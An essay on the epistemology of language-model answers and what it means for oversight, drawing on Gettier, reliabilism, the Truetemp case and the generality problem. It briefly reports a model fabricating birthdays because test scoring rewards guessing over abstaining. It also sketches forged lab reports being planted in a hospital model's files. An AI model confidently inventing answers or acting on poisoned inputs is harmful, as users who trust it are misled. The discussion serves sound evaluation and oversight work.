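# Whether reliably correct answers from language models count as knowledge, and what follows for oversight

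## What it means for a model's answer to count as knowledge

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks what knowledge is and how people come to have it. Language models have given it a new kind of case. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Models now answer correctly at high rates in many fields, and many people believe their answers. Philosophers disagree about whether a source that is merely reliable knows anything, and about whether people who trust it gain knowledge. This matters in practice because regulators, hospitals and companies have to decide when people may act on a model's answer without checking it.

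Suppose a student asks a chatbot when the Battle of Hastings took place and believes its correct answer, 1066. Whether the model knows the date and whether the student now knows it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Someone can learn the time from a good clock even though the clock knows nothing. Conversely, the model might know the date, but if the student would believe any chatbot, even an unreliable one, it is doubtful that she has learned it. An article in Communications of the ACM takes its questions about chatbots from the philosophy of testimony, which studies how people learn from what others tell them. The article leaves open whether a speaker must know something, or only believe it, for a hearer to learn it from them.

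### Justified true belief

On the traditional definition, a person knows that something is the case when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded rather than a lucky guess. A gambler who feels sure that red will come up, and turns out to be right, has a true belief but not knowledge, because he had no justification for it.

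In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these conditions are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good evidence for it. But he doesn't know it, because his evidence is about Jones's coins, while the conclusion is true because of his own.

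Many philosophers have since tried to say what Smith lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* lists half a dozen proposals. One is that a known belief must be safe, meaning it could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it. Another comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's abilities or character. On this view, knowledge is roughly success through ability.

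Philosophers also disagree about whether a believer must have access to her justification. Internalists hold that she must be able to find, on reflection, what supports her belief, and externalists deny this. Externalists build on cases like that of a four-year-old who recognises her mother's voice on the phone but can't say what it is about the voice. It would be odd to deny that she knows who is calling. The best-known externalist view, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. Internalists tend to start from people who must answer for what they believe, such as jurors. If a juror had no reason to trust her method at the time, she can't defend herself much by pointing out that the method was in fact a good one.

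An internalist asks what reasons the student has for believing the answer, such as earlier answers she checked or a source she followed up. An externalist asks whether believing this model on questions of this kind in fact leads to the truth, whatever reasons she could give. The internalist's demand may be hard to meet. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus reviews the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots pose a new problem.

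Whether a model itself knows something depends first on whether it has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey positions that range from calling talk of a model's beliefs a category error to the view of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that a system that answers questions must have the beliefs that answering presupposes. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose a test that would count an internal state as belief-like if it tracks the truth, coheres with other such states, can be decoded by the same method across subjects, and guides the model's output. Current methods do badly at finding such states. Researchers have trained probes, small classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity, and some did worse than chance when the statements were negated.

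Writing from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) say in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that what matters for safety is the effect these systems have, whether or not they form justified beliefs. In a footnote, they add the externalist view that systems can give justified outputs without understanding truth, "so long as they can reliably track it". On this view, "the model knows" means at most that its answers meet the conditions on knowledge other than belief. This is a weaker claim than saying that a person knows something, but it may be all that someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs.

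### How a model arrives at an answer

A model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

In pretraining, developers adjust the network's numerical weights over a body of text, often trillions of words long, so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next. Millière and Buckner describe the resulting model as good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Developers then train it on examples of questions with suitable responses, and after that on feedback, typically human rankings of its own responses. Many recent models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When somebody asks a question, software uses the network's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the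 text, and runs the network again. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, which developers call sampling, so the same question can get different answers.

This hardly matters for the date of the Battle of Hastings, which appears in so many texts that nearly all the probability falls on 1066, but it matters a good deal for obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

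That was in May 2025, and newer models do better, but the explanation is general. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one by one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but the usual tests discourage that, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small *p* is. For a birthday, *p* is 1 in 365, according to *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of this research.

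Such a guess is occasionally right. Suppose a user asks a model with an excellent record for a stranger's birthday, and the model guesses the correct date by luck. She is in Smith's position. Her belief is true, and the model's record gives her a decent reason for it, but this answer did not come from whatever produced that record. The model may present the date just as confidently as it presented 1066.

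A model can also be correct by luck without guessing. It may be "right for the wrong reasons", in Millière and Buckner's phrase, because the question was in its training data or because a superficial pattern in the wording happens to go with the correct answer. Asking the question again won't expose this luck, since the model may give the same answer every time, but changing it slightly might.

### What an overseer certifies

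The people responsible for how a model is used oversee it by checking, limiting and correcting it. They can approve its work in two ways. Output certification means approving a single answer or decision after checking it, as when an editor reads a model's translation of a contract before it goes out. Process certification means approving a system or method for a kind of task, so that people may rely on its individual outputs unchecked, as when a company tests the model on a batch of contracts and then lets staff send out its translations unread.

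"Process" can mean three things here. It can mean the operations inside the network that led from one question to one answer. It can mean the system's behaviour on a kind of task, such as how often it translates contracts correctly and what kinds of mistakes it makes. It can also mean the way developers built and tested the system, including the data they chose and the checks they ran before release. Evidence about one of these is only indirect evidence about the others. For example, a translation system with a good record may have got a particular clause right by reproducing a stock phrase that happened to fit, and a developer can follow every recommended procedure and still release a poor system.

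In practice, certifiers often approve a process by checking a sample of its outputs and inferring how the system will behave on other questions. If 300 answers chosen at random contain no errors, an inspector can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 checks without an error only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds only if the questions people later ask resemble the ones in the sample, which the calculation cannot establish.

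What the inspector counts matters as well. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy. But a user who has received an answer wants to know what share of the model's given answers are right, which is about 24% for o4-mini and 46% for the newer model.

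### Craig's good informant

None of these measurements required the word "knowledge", but looking at what people use the word for gives one reason to think it might still be useful. Queloz remarks in *Our most abstract concepts emerged as solutions to our needs* that a dog who knows where his food is seems to get by without the concept of knowledge. So why do people have it?

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, the British philosopher Edward Craig (1990) takes up this question before trying to define knowledge. He imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone on the ground wants to find out whether a tiger is coming, and someone at the top of a tree can see whether it is. The inquirer needs a way to pick out good informants, and Craig hypothesizes that this need is at the core of the concept of knowledge. Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogical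 Method in Epistemology*, list the marks of a good informant. He is honest, available, understandable, able to get the inquirer to believe him, and as likely to be right as the inquirer's needs require. He is also detectable, meaning that he has some property, such as being up the tree, that the inquirer can notice and that correlates closely with being right. Craig intends these marks to describe the typical case and expects exceptions.

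So far the standard depends on who is asking, but it rises once people start recommending informants to others. MacBain (2004), in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, quotes the central passage, where Craig writes that to say someone knows is "certifying him as an informant". The recommender has "no idea of the practical needs of the many people" who may act on the recommendation, and so sets a very high standard. Craig uses this to explain why luck rules out knowledge, since the most demanding of those people would not accept an informant who was right by accident.

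An overseer who approves a model for public use is much like Craig's recommender, because she vouches for it to strangers without knowing how much depends on the answers they get. On Craig's account, asking whether the model knows is roughly asking whether she could recommend it to all of them. Detectability also matters, because a model that is usually right about case law but sometimes makes up a case is a poor informant for anyone who can't tell the real cases from the invented ones.

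The philosopher Richard Feldman objected that such a high bar is useless in ordinary life, since we could hardly ever recommend anyone to ask about where to get the best coffee. MacBain replies that even when asking about coffee, people look for someone very likely to be right, but this reply seems a bit weak. An overseer can give a better answer, because a certificate can list the tasks and stakes it covers.

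A greater difficulty is that Craig's informant is a person who understands why the inquirer is asking. Craig contrasts informants with mere sources of information, from which people can learn things without being told anything. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, suggests that models may be sources of information, like reliable clocks, and argues that real assertion requires a respect for the hearer's purposes of which present models are incapable. But Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and lose patience with evasive replies, which nobody does with a thermometer. As Petruzella makes clear, this observation is about how people treat the outputs and leaves open what the outputs are. It still bears on oversight, because an overseer would only need to check a thermometer's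 readings but would also have to worry about an informant's honesty.

### Whether error rates are enough

A blunter view is that an overseer can ignore knowledge and needs only the error rates for the task and some idea of how much harm an error would do. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, argues that the concept of knowledge is a relic that does harm. His main example is how a concern with knowledge distorts criminal courts' use of statistics.

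Enoch (2025), in *Law, Philosophy and the Susceptible Skins of Living Beings*, makes a related argument about judges. Suppose a clerk tells a judge that epistemologists have discovered a further condition on knowledge. Enoch says no good judge would change a ruling because of that alone, since rulings affect real people and the reasons for them should be practical. He applies this to an old puzzle about a bus that has caused some harm. In one version, a witness who is about 70% reliable testifies that the bus was blue. In the other, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 70% of the buses on that road. Courts will find against the company in the first version but not in the second. Perhaps this is because the witness can give the court knowledge and the market share can't. Enoch accepts that this might explain the courts' practice but denies that it could justify it.

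Enoch's argument applies to models up to a point. A regulator who withdrew a useful and accurate system because of a new paper on Gettier cases would be making the mistake he describes. He does not rule out using philosophy in such decisions, but he says that anyone who invokes a philosophical notion of knowledge has to show why it should matter in practice.

The distinction between knowledge and merely correct answers would matter to overseers only if it helped them predict mistakes. An error rate summarises answers that somebody has already checked, but an overseer is deciding about answers that nobody will check, to questions that may be unlike those in the test. Past successes that came from stock phrases or leaked test questions are a bad guide to later performance, even when the measured error rate is very low. Philosophers since Gettier have tried to say what separates such successes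 from knowledge. If the features they have proposed, such as ability and safety, help predict mistakes that the error rate doesn't reveal, an overseer has a practical reason to look for those features, whatever she calls them.

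## An implanted thermometer: is being reliable enough to know?

In 1973 the Australian philosopher David Armstrong compared a person who knows something to a thermometer. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees when it is 20 degrees because the laws of nature tie the reading to the temperature. Armstrong applied the comparison to beliefs that people don't infer from other beliefs, such as the belief that it is raining when they look out of the window. According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that such a belief is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through the laws of nature. The believer doesn't have to be able to say what those properties are.

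The American philosopher Alvin Goldman built a general theory of justification, called process reliabilism, on a similar idea. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation lead to error much of the time, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to the truth. He concluded that the good ways of forming beliefs differ from the bad ones in their reliability, or tendency to produce true beliefs. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpsed it from far off, because distant glimpses mislead people more often. Goldman sets no exact threshold for how reliable a process must be. A justified belief can be false, since a reliable process can sometimes go wrong.

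Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even good reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true. This gives his theory two main clauses:

- A belief that comes from a process with no beliefs among its inputs, such as sight, is justified if the process is reliable.
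- A belief that comes from a process that works on other beliefs, such as inference, is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and those other beliefs are justified.

Goldman concedes in a note that small risks of error can add up when a long argument applies the clause about inference many times. If each of twenty steps is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument is free of mistakes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), although every step passes his test. He replies that he was trying to capture the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about this problem. That is a reasonable defence of his analysis, but the risk remains for anyone who relies on a model's long chain of reasoning.

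Goldman also noticed that a believer can have good reason to distrust a process that is in fact reliable. In his example, Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are inventions. He has good reason to believe them but goes on trusting his memories, which happen to be accurate. Philosophers call the parents' story a defeater, a reason to give up a belief. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him to drop the belief if he had used it too. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him. Goldman admits that "available" is vague, but he means processes such as recalling evidence one already has, and doesn't require people to gather more.

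### Frequency and propensity

A "tendency" to produce true beliefs can be a frequency, the share of true beliefs among those the process actually produces. It can also be a propensity, which includes what the process would produce in situations that never arise. Goldman left open which he meant, because people ordinarily assume that the two go together, but they can differ. If a thermometer's needle is stuck at 20 in a storeroom that air conditioning keeps at 20, every reading so far has been correct, but it would read 20 at any temperature. In *Knowledge and Reliability*, Nagel (2012) takes reliabilism to be about the propensity. She calls reliability "a modal notion, and not a diachronic one", meaning that it concerns what would happen and not just a run of successes over time.

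A model's test score is the frequency with which it answered correctly, but an overseer mostly cares about its propensity to answer correctly. She can investigate this more easily in a model than in a person, since she can put the same question to it in fifty different wordings. But a developer can change a model's propensities overnight with an update, and the old record then describes a system that nobody is using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports a milder version of this problem, raised by the philosopher Matthew Frise. Weather forecasts are more reliable than they were twenty years ago, so a reliabilist judging a belief based on a forecast has to say which period counts. For a model, the version now in use is fairly clearly the one that counts in practice.

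### Truetemp and Norman

In 1990 the American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a version of Armstrong's thermometer implanted in a man's head. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (Sankey 2022) quotes the passage in full. An experimental surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp that is both an accurate thermometer and a computer capable of generating thoughts. The device senses the temperature at his scalp and makes him think of that temperature. He doesn't know it is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer, because the device also makes him accept the thoughts unreflectively. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is, but Lehrer says that he surely does not know this.

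Laurence BonJour had made much the same objection in 1980 with a clairvoyant called Norman. Norman's power is completely reliable, but he has never checked it and has no evidence for or against his having it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) sets out BonJour's argument that this belief is irrational whether or not Norman believes he is clairvoyant. If he does, he has no reason to, so his belief in his power can't support his belief about the President. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the President is, and he ought to dismiss the belief as a hunch.

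The internalist argument from the two cases runs roughly as follows:

1. A reliable process produced the belief.
2. As far as the believer can tell, the belief is no different from a stray hunch.
3. It is irrational to keep a belief that one can't tell from a stray hunch.
4. A belief that it is irrational to keep is not justified, and so is not knowledge.
5. Therefore a reliable process is not enough for justification or knowledge.

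Many people share the verdict on Truetemp, and according to Nagel even Goldman does. The principle behind it is harder to defend. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, objects that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of rational and responsible belief. Moon, in *How to Use Cognitive Faculties You Never Knew You Had*, points out that if justified belief required a justified belief that one's method is reliable, that further belief would need another to justify it, and so on without end. The requirement would also mean that small children, who have no views about their methods, have no justified beliefs. An internalist can ask for less, for example that the believer's memory hold evidence of a good track record, whether or not she ever consults it. Moon rejects this too, arguing that infants know things before they have such evidence.

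### Who is Truetemp when a model answers?

A language model could correspond to either Truetemp or the device in Lehrer's story, depending on whose knowledge is in question. If we ask whether the model knows, the model is Truetemp and the developers who trained it are the surgeon. If we ask whether the user knows, the user is Truetemp, the model is the device, and whoever gave her the model is the surgeon.

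Neither comparison fits exactly. Lehrer's surgeon built an instrument for one purpose and gave it a sensor. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict text, so the network's accuracy about the world is partly a by-product. The surgeon also operated on a man who already had beliefs and ways of checking them, whereas a model has no earlier mind for training to intrude on. The user, unlike the surgeon's patient, knows that she is consulting a device. These differences affect how well the reliabilists' replies apply here.

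A reliabilist can accept that Truetemp knows, but then has to explain why he seems not to. Goldman's explanation, which Nagel discusses, is that people judge a case by comparing it with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Truetemp's way resembles none of the good ones, so people judge it unfavourably, even though it is reliable and reliability is what makes the good ones good. Nagel objects that an unfamiliar method should leave people with no clear reaction rather than a negative one. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, thinks that Lehrer's story leaves too much out. Real people who receive new perceptual faculties adapt through a long and difficult process, acquiring new skills as their neural circuitry reorganises. Truetemp must have had all of this done for him, and Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think his beliefs unjustified.

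If Truetemp knows the temperature, then a model that answers reliably in some field meets the same condition for knowledge, however strange its workings are. Goldman's explanation also points to a risk for oversight, since someone who judges by resemblance may distrust an accurate system because it is strange, or trust an inaccurate one because it writes like a doctor.

Nagel doubts that Truetemp is reliable. The device makes him think of a temperature, but on the natural reading of the story he believes it only once he accepts the thought, and accepting odd thoughts for no reason is generally a bad method. An internalist can answer that the device makes him accept only temperature thoughts, which are always accurate. Whoever is right about Truetemp, separating these two stages helps explain what is wrong with the student who would believe any chatbot. Her way of accepting answers is unreliable,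 even if the model's part of the process is reliable.

Other philosophers agree that Norman's belief is unjustified but say this is because he has a defeater, a good reason to doubt it. BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence either way, but Moon considers a Norman who is an ordinary adult apart from his power. Such a man presumably knows that people don't find themselves with true beliefs about where the President is, so he should doubt that he formed this one reliably. Moon compares him to a woman who knows she has taken a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate guitars. She isn't justified in believing there is a guitar in front of her, even if the drug hasn't affected her and the guitar is real. Ghijsen (2016), in *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically*, also appeals to defeat after arguing that other reliabilist replies fail. This approach requires less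 of believers than BonJour does, because they don't need evidence that their method works as long as they have no good reason to doubt it. Infants meet this requirement.

Many models would not pass on every question. Their training text contains plenty of warnings that language models make up birthdays and court cases. A model that would repeat this warning if asked, and still gives a stranger's birthday, is in the position of Moon's Norman even when the date is correct. A user who has read the same warnings has a defeater too. A certificate can give her a reason to set them aside for the tasks it covers. But Goldman's original condition has trouble when one defeater defeats another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the user had recalled only the warnings, she would have dropped her belief, so the condition seems to count it as unjustified even though the certificate counters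 the warnings.

One can also object to where Truetemp's ability came from. Jack Lyons, whose view Beddor explains, holds that a belief not based on inference must, to be justified, come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. He contrasts Norman with Nyrmoon, an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and who seems justified although he has never thought about its reliability. Beddor answers with Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the power but gained an even more reliable one when she was exposed to radioactive waste an hour after birth. It is hard to see why her beliefs should count for less than his. Sankey compares Truetemp with an archer, who becomes skilled through instruction and long practice, and says that Truetemp has a reliable process but no skill. But hardly anyone learns to see or remember that way, so such training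 can't be a general requirement. Breyer and Greco, whom Moon cites, instead require the process to be integrated with the rest of the believer's cognitive character.

Here a model does better than Truetemp. Training built up its ability to translate through many small corrections, which is closer to practice than to surgery, though an algorithm made the corrections. The requirement of integration is the most useful of these ideas for an overseer, because she can test for it. Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature lack integration because they are cut off from everything else he could use to check them. An overseer can test whether a model's answer about a drug's dose agrees with its other statements about that drug, and whether the model revises the answer when it receives good evidence against it. An answer that the model has merely memorised is more likely to fail these tests.

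### The deceived believer

A converse objection is that a belief can be justified without being reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* traces it to work by Stewart Cohen and Lehrer in 1983 and by Cohen alone in 1984. In Beddor's version, a demon gives a woman, Renée, all the experiences of an ordinary life. She seems to pick up a cup of coffee in the morning, but there is no cup. In her world, perception almost always produces false beliefs, so process reliabilism implies that her belief about the cup is unjustified. Yet she has the same experiences as someone who is holding a cup, and it seems wrong to say that only one of them has a justified belief.

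Some reliabilists reply that Renée is blameless but not justified, like a driver who does 61 in a 60 zone because his speedometer has broken without his noticing and reads 59. Beddor is not fully convinced, because it is unclear what else Renée ought to believe. She would hardly do better to deny that she is holding a cup, or to suspend judgement about it. Others say she is justified, because what matters is whether a process is reliable in our world or under normal conditions. Goldman had already considered such a move for the opposite case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. But the move doesn't solve the problem of Truetemp, because his surgeon designed the device to track the temperature, and under normal conditions it does.

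Suppose an attacker plants forged laboratory reports in the files that a hospital's model reads. The model reasons as well as before but reaches false conclusions, so it is still conditionally reliable even though its answers no longer are. An overseer who checked only the answers might replace a good model when she ought to secure the files. If she checked only the reasoning, she would miss the false conclusions. A doctor who sees no sign of the attack is as reasonable in trusting the model as she was the day before, but her patients are in more danger. A certifier therefore has to decide which conditions count as normal, much as the reliabilist does, and state them in the certificate.

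### Whether citing reasons helps

Truetemp can't give any reason for his belief, whereas a model usually can. But suppose the surgeon had added a second device, which supplied Truetemp with a plausible reason for whatever temperature came into his head, such as soft tar on the road or people wearing coats. He would sound better informed, but his reasons would add nothing to the justification of his belief, because the device would have supplied equally good ones for a wrong temperature. On Goldman's theory, whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Someone may have a good argument for a conclusion but believe it out of wishful thinking, and then the argument doesn't justify her belief. So the objection applies to a model too unless the reasons it cites helped to produce its answer, and a fluent explanation doesn't show that they did.

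Where the reasons came from matters less for the user. If a model gives her a sound argument that she can check, she has a good reason to believe the conclusion even if the model reached it another way.

### Hila's argument

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but lack what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge. Someone has reflective knowledge when she has a justified true belief and is aware that her way of forming it is reliable. A person who follows a proof of Pythagoras's theorem can see why the theorem is true, and Hila thinks that human knowledge grows because people can examine its grounds in this way. On this view, models have no access to ground truth, since they learn from samples that people control and they can't evaluate evidence. They also have no access to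 the reasons why what they have learned is well founded, so they "do not know why they know as humans do" and can only pass on what people have already reasoned through.

Truetemp shows that lacking direct contact with the facts and lacking reasons for an answer are separate deficiencies. His sensor puts him in direct contact with the temperature, but he has no idea why he is right. A model without tools is roughly the reverse case, since it has no sensor but can often give a decent argument. Developers can also connect a model to instruments or let it run programs, so that it can compare its answers with something other than its training text. A model passes on what people have already worked out when it gives the date of a battle, but not when it correctly proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, because there was no earlier proof to pass on.

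The claim about reflection is harder to assess because it is unclear what would satisfy it. If a model only had to give reasons and judge how likely it is to be right, researchers could measure how well it does both. But Hila also requires the model to represent to itself the conditions under which what it has learned counts as knowledge. Hila sets aside theories of such higher-order awareness, so the argument doesn't establish that models lack it. BonJour's difficulty also applies here, since most people couldn't explain why their own memory is reliable.

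Hila's answer to that last point is that individuals don't have to do all the reflecting themselves. Commuters can rely on a bridge because structural engineers apply standards that other people have tested and can revise. Hila thinks users can't rely on a model in the same way, even if its developers and testers have done their work, because an engineer can examine the reasons behind the standards, while nobody can yet follow how a large network reaches a particular answer. Methods that try to explain single outputs after the fact often leave several explanations equally plausible. In Hila's view, even a perfect explanation wouldn't give the model reflective knowledge, but it would let people judge the model's decisions for themselves. This is a good reason to want to see inside models, but it doesn't show that testing is worthless until we can, since people relied on willow bark, and later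 aspirin, long before anyone knew how they worked.

Hila may also concede too much by allowing that models meet the reliabilist standard. The model that invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai would have dated the Battle of Hastings correctly. Its answer about a birthday can be classed as an answer from that model, an answer to a factual question, or an answer about an obscure date, and each class has a different error rate. Reliabilists have to say which error rate counts, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem.

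## An image classifier that fails on tilted vehicles: which process is being judged?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "school bus", to a picture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels. They took computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, 20 of them vehicles, and made pictures of each against a plain background. The classifier correctly labelled 83% of the pictures that showed the objects from ordinary angles, slightly better than its 77% on photographs. The researchers then turned and moved the objects at random. For the median object, the classifier was right only about 3% of the time. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough, and a tilt of as little as eight degrees could cause an error.

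Inception-v3 is old, and its failures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. But the philosopher Stefan Buijsman has used the gap between the two figures to raise a question about justification. A user who can't see the picture might believe whatever label the classifier gives it. If the picture shows an upright bus from the front and the label is "school bus", is her belief justified? A process reliabilist would say that depends on how reliable the process behind it is. If the process is 83% reliable, there is some case for calling her belief justified, and if it is 3% reliable, there is none, yet both figures describe the same program.

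Neither figure measures how often the classifier would be right about pictures from a roadside camera. Random poses show a bus upside down as often as upright, but buses on real streets are almost always upright. If one picture in ten showed an odd pose and the rest showed ordinary angles, the classifier would be right about 75% of the time (0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 3%). If only one in a hundred did, it would be right about 82% of the time. So its reliability depends partly on which pictures we count and in what proportions.

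### One belief, many process types

Ordinary eyesight raises the same difficulty. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who looks out a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She knows trees well, and her belief is plainly justified. The events in her eyes and brain that led to the belief happened only once, so they have no success rate of their own. Only a process type has one, meaning a general kind of process that can occur many times.

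But those events belong to many process types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She recognised a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. She also identified the species of a tree through a window pane, which is a solid obstruction, and identifying trees behind solid obstructions is usually unreliable. To solve the generality problem, reliabilists have to say which of these types determines whether she is justified.

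The type of process being judged can clearly be too narrow or too broad. Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, explains both errors using Feldman's names for them. The "single case" problem arises when a type is so narrow that only one act ever falls under it. Its reliability is then 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, so every lucky guess counts as justified. The "no distinction" problem arises when a type is so broad that it groups good beliefs with bad ones. If the type is simply believing what the classifier outputs, a label for a clear front view is no better justified than a label for a bus on its roof.

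Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a rule that chooses a type between these extremes. It must be principled, it must classify beliefs plausibly, and it must stay true to reliabilism, so it can't just name "belief based on good evidence" as a type. They illustrate the first requirement with a theory that horse races are won by "the suitable type" of horse, which explains nothing if we can tell which type was suitable only by seeing which horse won. Everyday categories don't supply the rule, since a hasty glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden but not to justify a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't supply it either, since a single act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

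### Rules for choosing the type

Juan Comesaña's rule classifies a process by the belief it produces and the evidence for that belief. The user's evidence is that the classifier output "school bus", so the reliability of the process is how often pictures given that label show a school bus. This is useful to know, and it excludes pictures given other labels. But the user would have the same evidence if the classifier had labelled a tilted fire engine "school bus". The rule can't separate that error from a correct answer unless she learns something about the picture.

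Comesaña's proposal also has trouble with beliefs that couldn't be false. Suppose someone believes that 347 is prime because a coin came down heads. Since 347 is prime however the coin lands, forming this belief on this evidence never leads to error, so the proposal seems to count it as justified. Jonathan Matheson, in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved and also commits reliabilism to new wrong verdicts.

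James Beebe, who doubted that readers of the Truetemp story grasp what it leaves out, has a statistical rule. He begins with acts that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure in the same kind of mind. He then divides them by every factor that makes a difference to how often the resulting beliefs are true. A factor F is relevant to a type A if

P(true belief | A and F) ≠ P(true belief | A)

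The type to judge is the broadest one that contains the act in question and that no relevant factor divides further. Pose is clearly a relevant factor for Inception-v3, so the rule puts upright and overturned buses into different types, as an overseer would want.

It is hard to know where to stop dividing the cases. Jack Lyons gives the example of someone who multiplies two numbers by adding them. With positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2. The method is right for 1% of pairs of numbers up to 10, 11% of pairs up to 3, and 25% of pairs up to 2. One more division leaves only 2 × 2, where the method is always right, though adding is still a bad way to multiply even in that case.

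Dutant and Olsson, in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013), prove that this is a general problem. Either Beebe's rule picks out no definite type, or it makes "reliable" mean the same as "true", because if a type contains both true and false beliefs, whatever distinguishes them is a relevant factor and divides the type again. Samuel Kampa accepts the refutation in *A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018) and offers a revised rule. Tolly (2019), in *Rejecting the New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, replies that on one reading the revised rule still makes types far too narrow, and on the other it doesn't settle what reliabilism implies. An evaluator faces the same danger in practice. If she keeps dividing her test results until every group is all right or all wrong, she will learn very little about whether the next answer will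 be right, even though her groups fit the test perfectly.

Olsson and Martin Jönsson start instead from how people ordinarily classify things. Someone who sees a kitchen chair will usually call it a chair, rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues explained this as a compromise between economy and usefulness. "Chair" is the broadest of the three categories that still tells us much about the object, such as that a person can sit on it. Olsson expects people to classify ways of forming beliefs similarly. If they watch a woman look at a tree in daylight, they will think of her as seeing a tree, and will agree both that seeing is reliable and that she is justified. He suggests testing this by showing film clips to two groups, asking one whether the person in each clip is justified and the other whether she formed her belief reliably.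 Jönsson's experiments found that people describe such clips with plain verbs like "seeing" and "hearing", and seldom mention the conditions.

Goldman put an awkward case to Olsson, in which John recognises Susan although something partly blocks his view of her. His process is reliable if we describe it as seeing, but not if we describe it as seeing with a partly blocked view. If we add that her face is visible and only her body is hidden, it counts as reliable once more. Further details could change the verdict again.

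Olsson may well be right about why people agree in everyday cases. He points out that reliabilists don't usually offer their theory as a method for deciding in practice who is justified, so it would be unfair to fault him for not supplying one. But people's agreement on a category doesn't make it a good guide to errors, which is a problem for anyone who does need such a method. People would naturally say the user believes the vehicle is a bus because the AI told her so, and that description applies whether the vehicle is upright or overturned.

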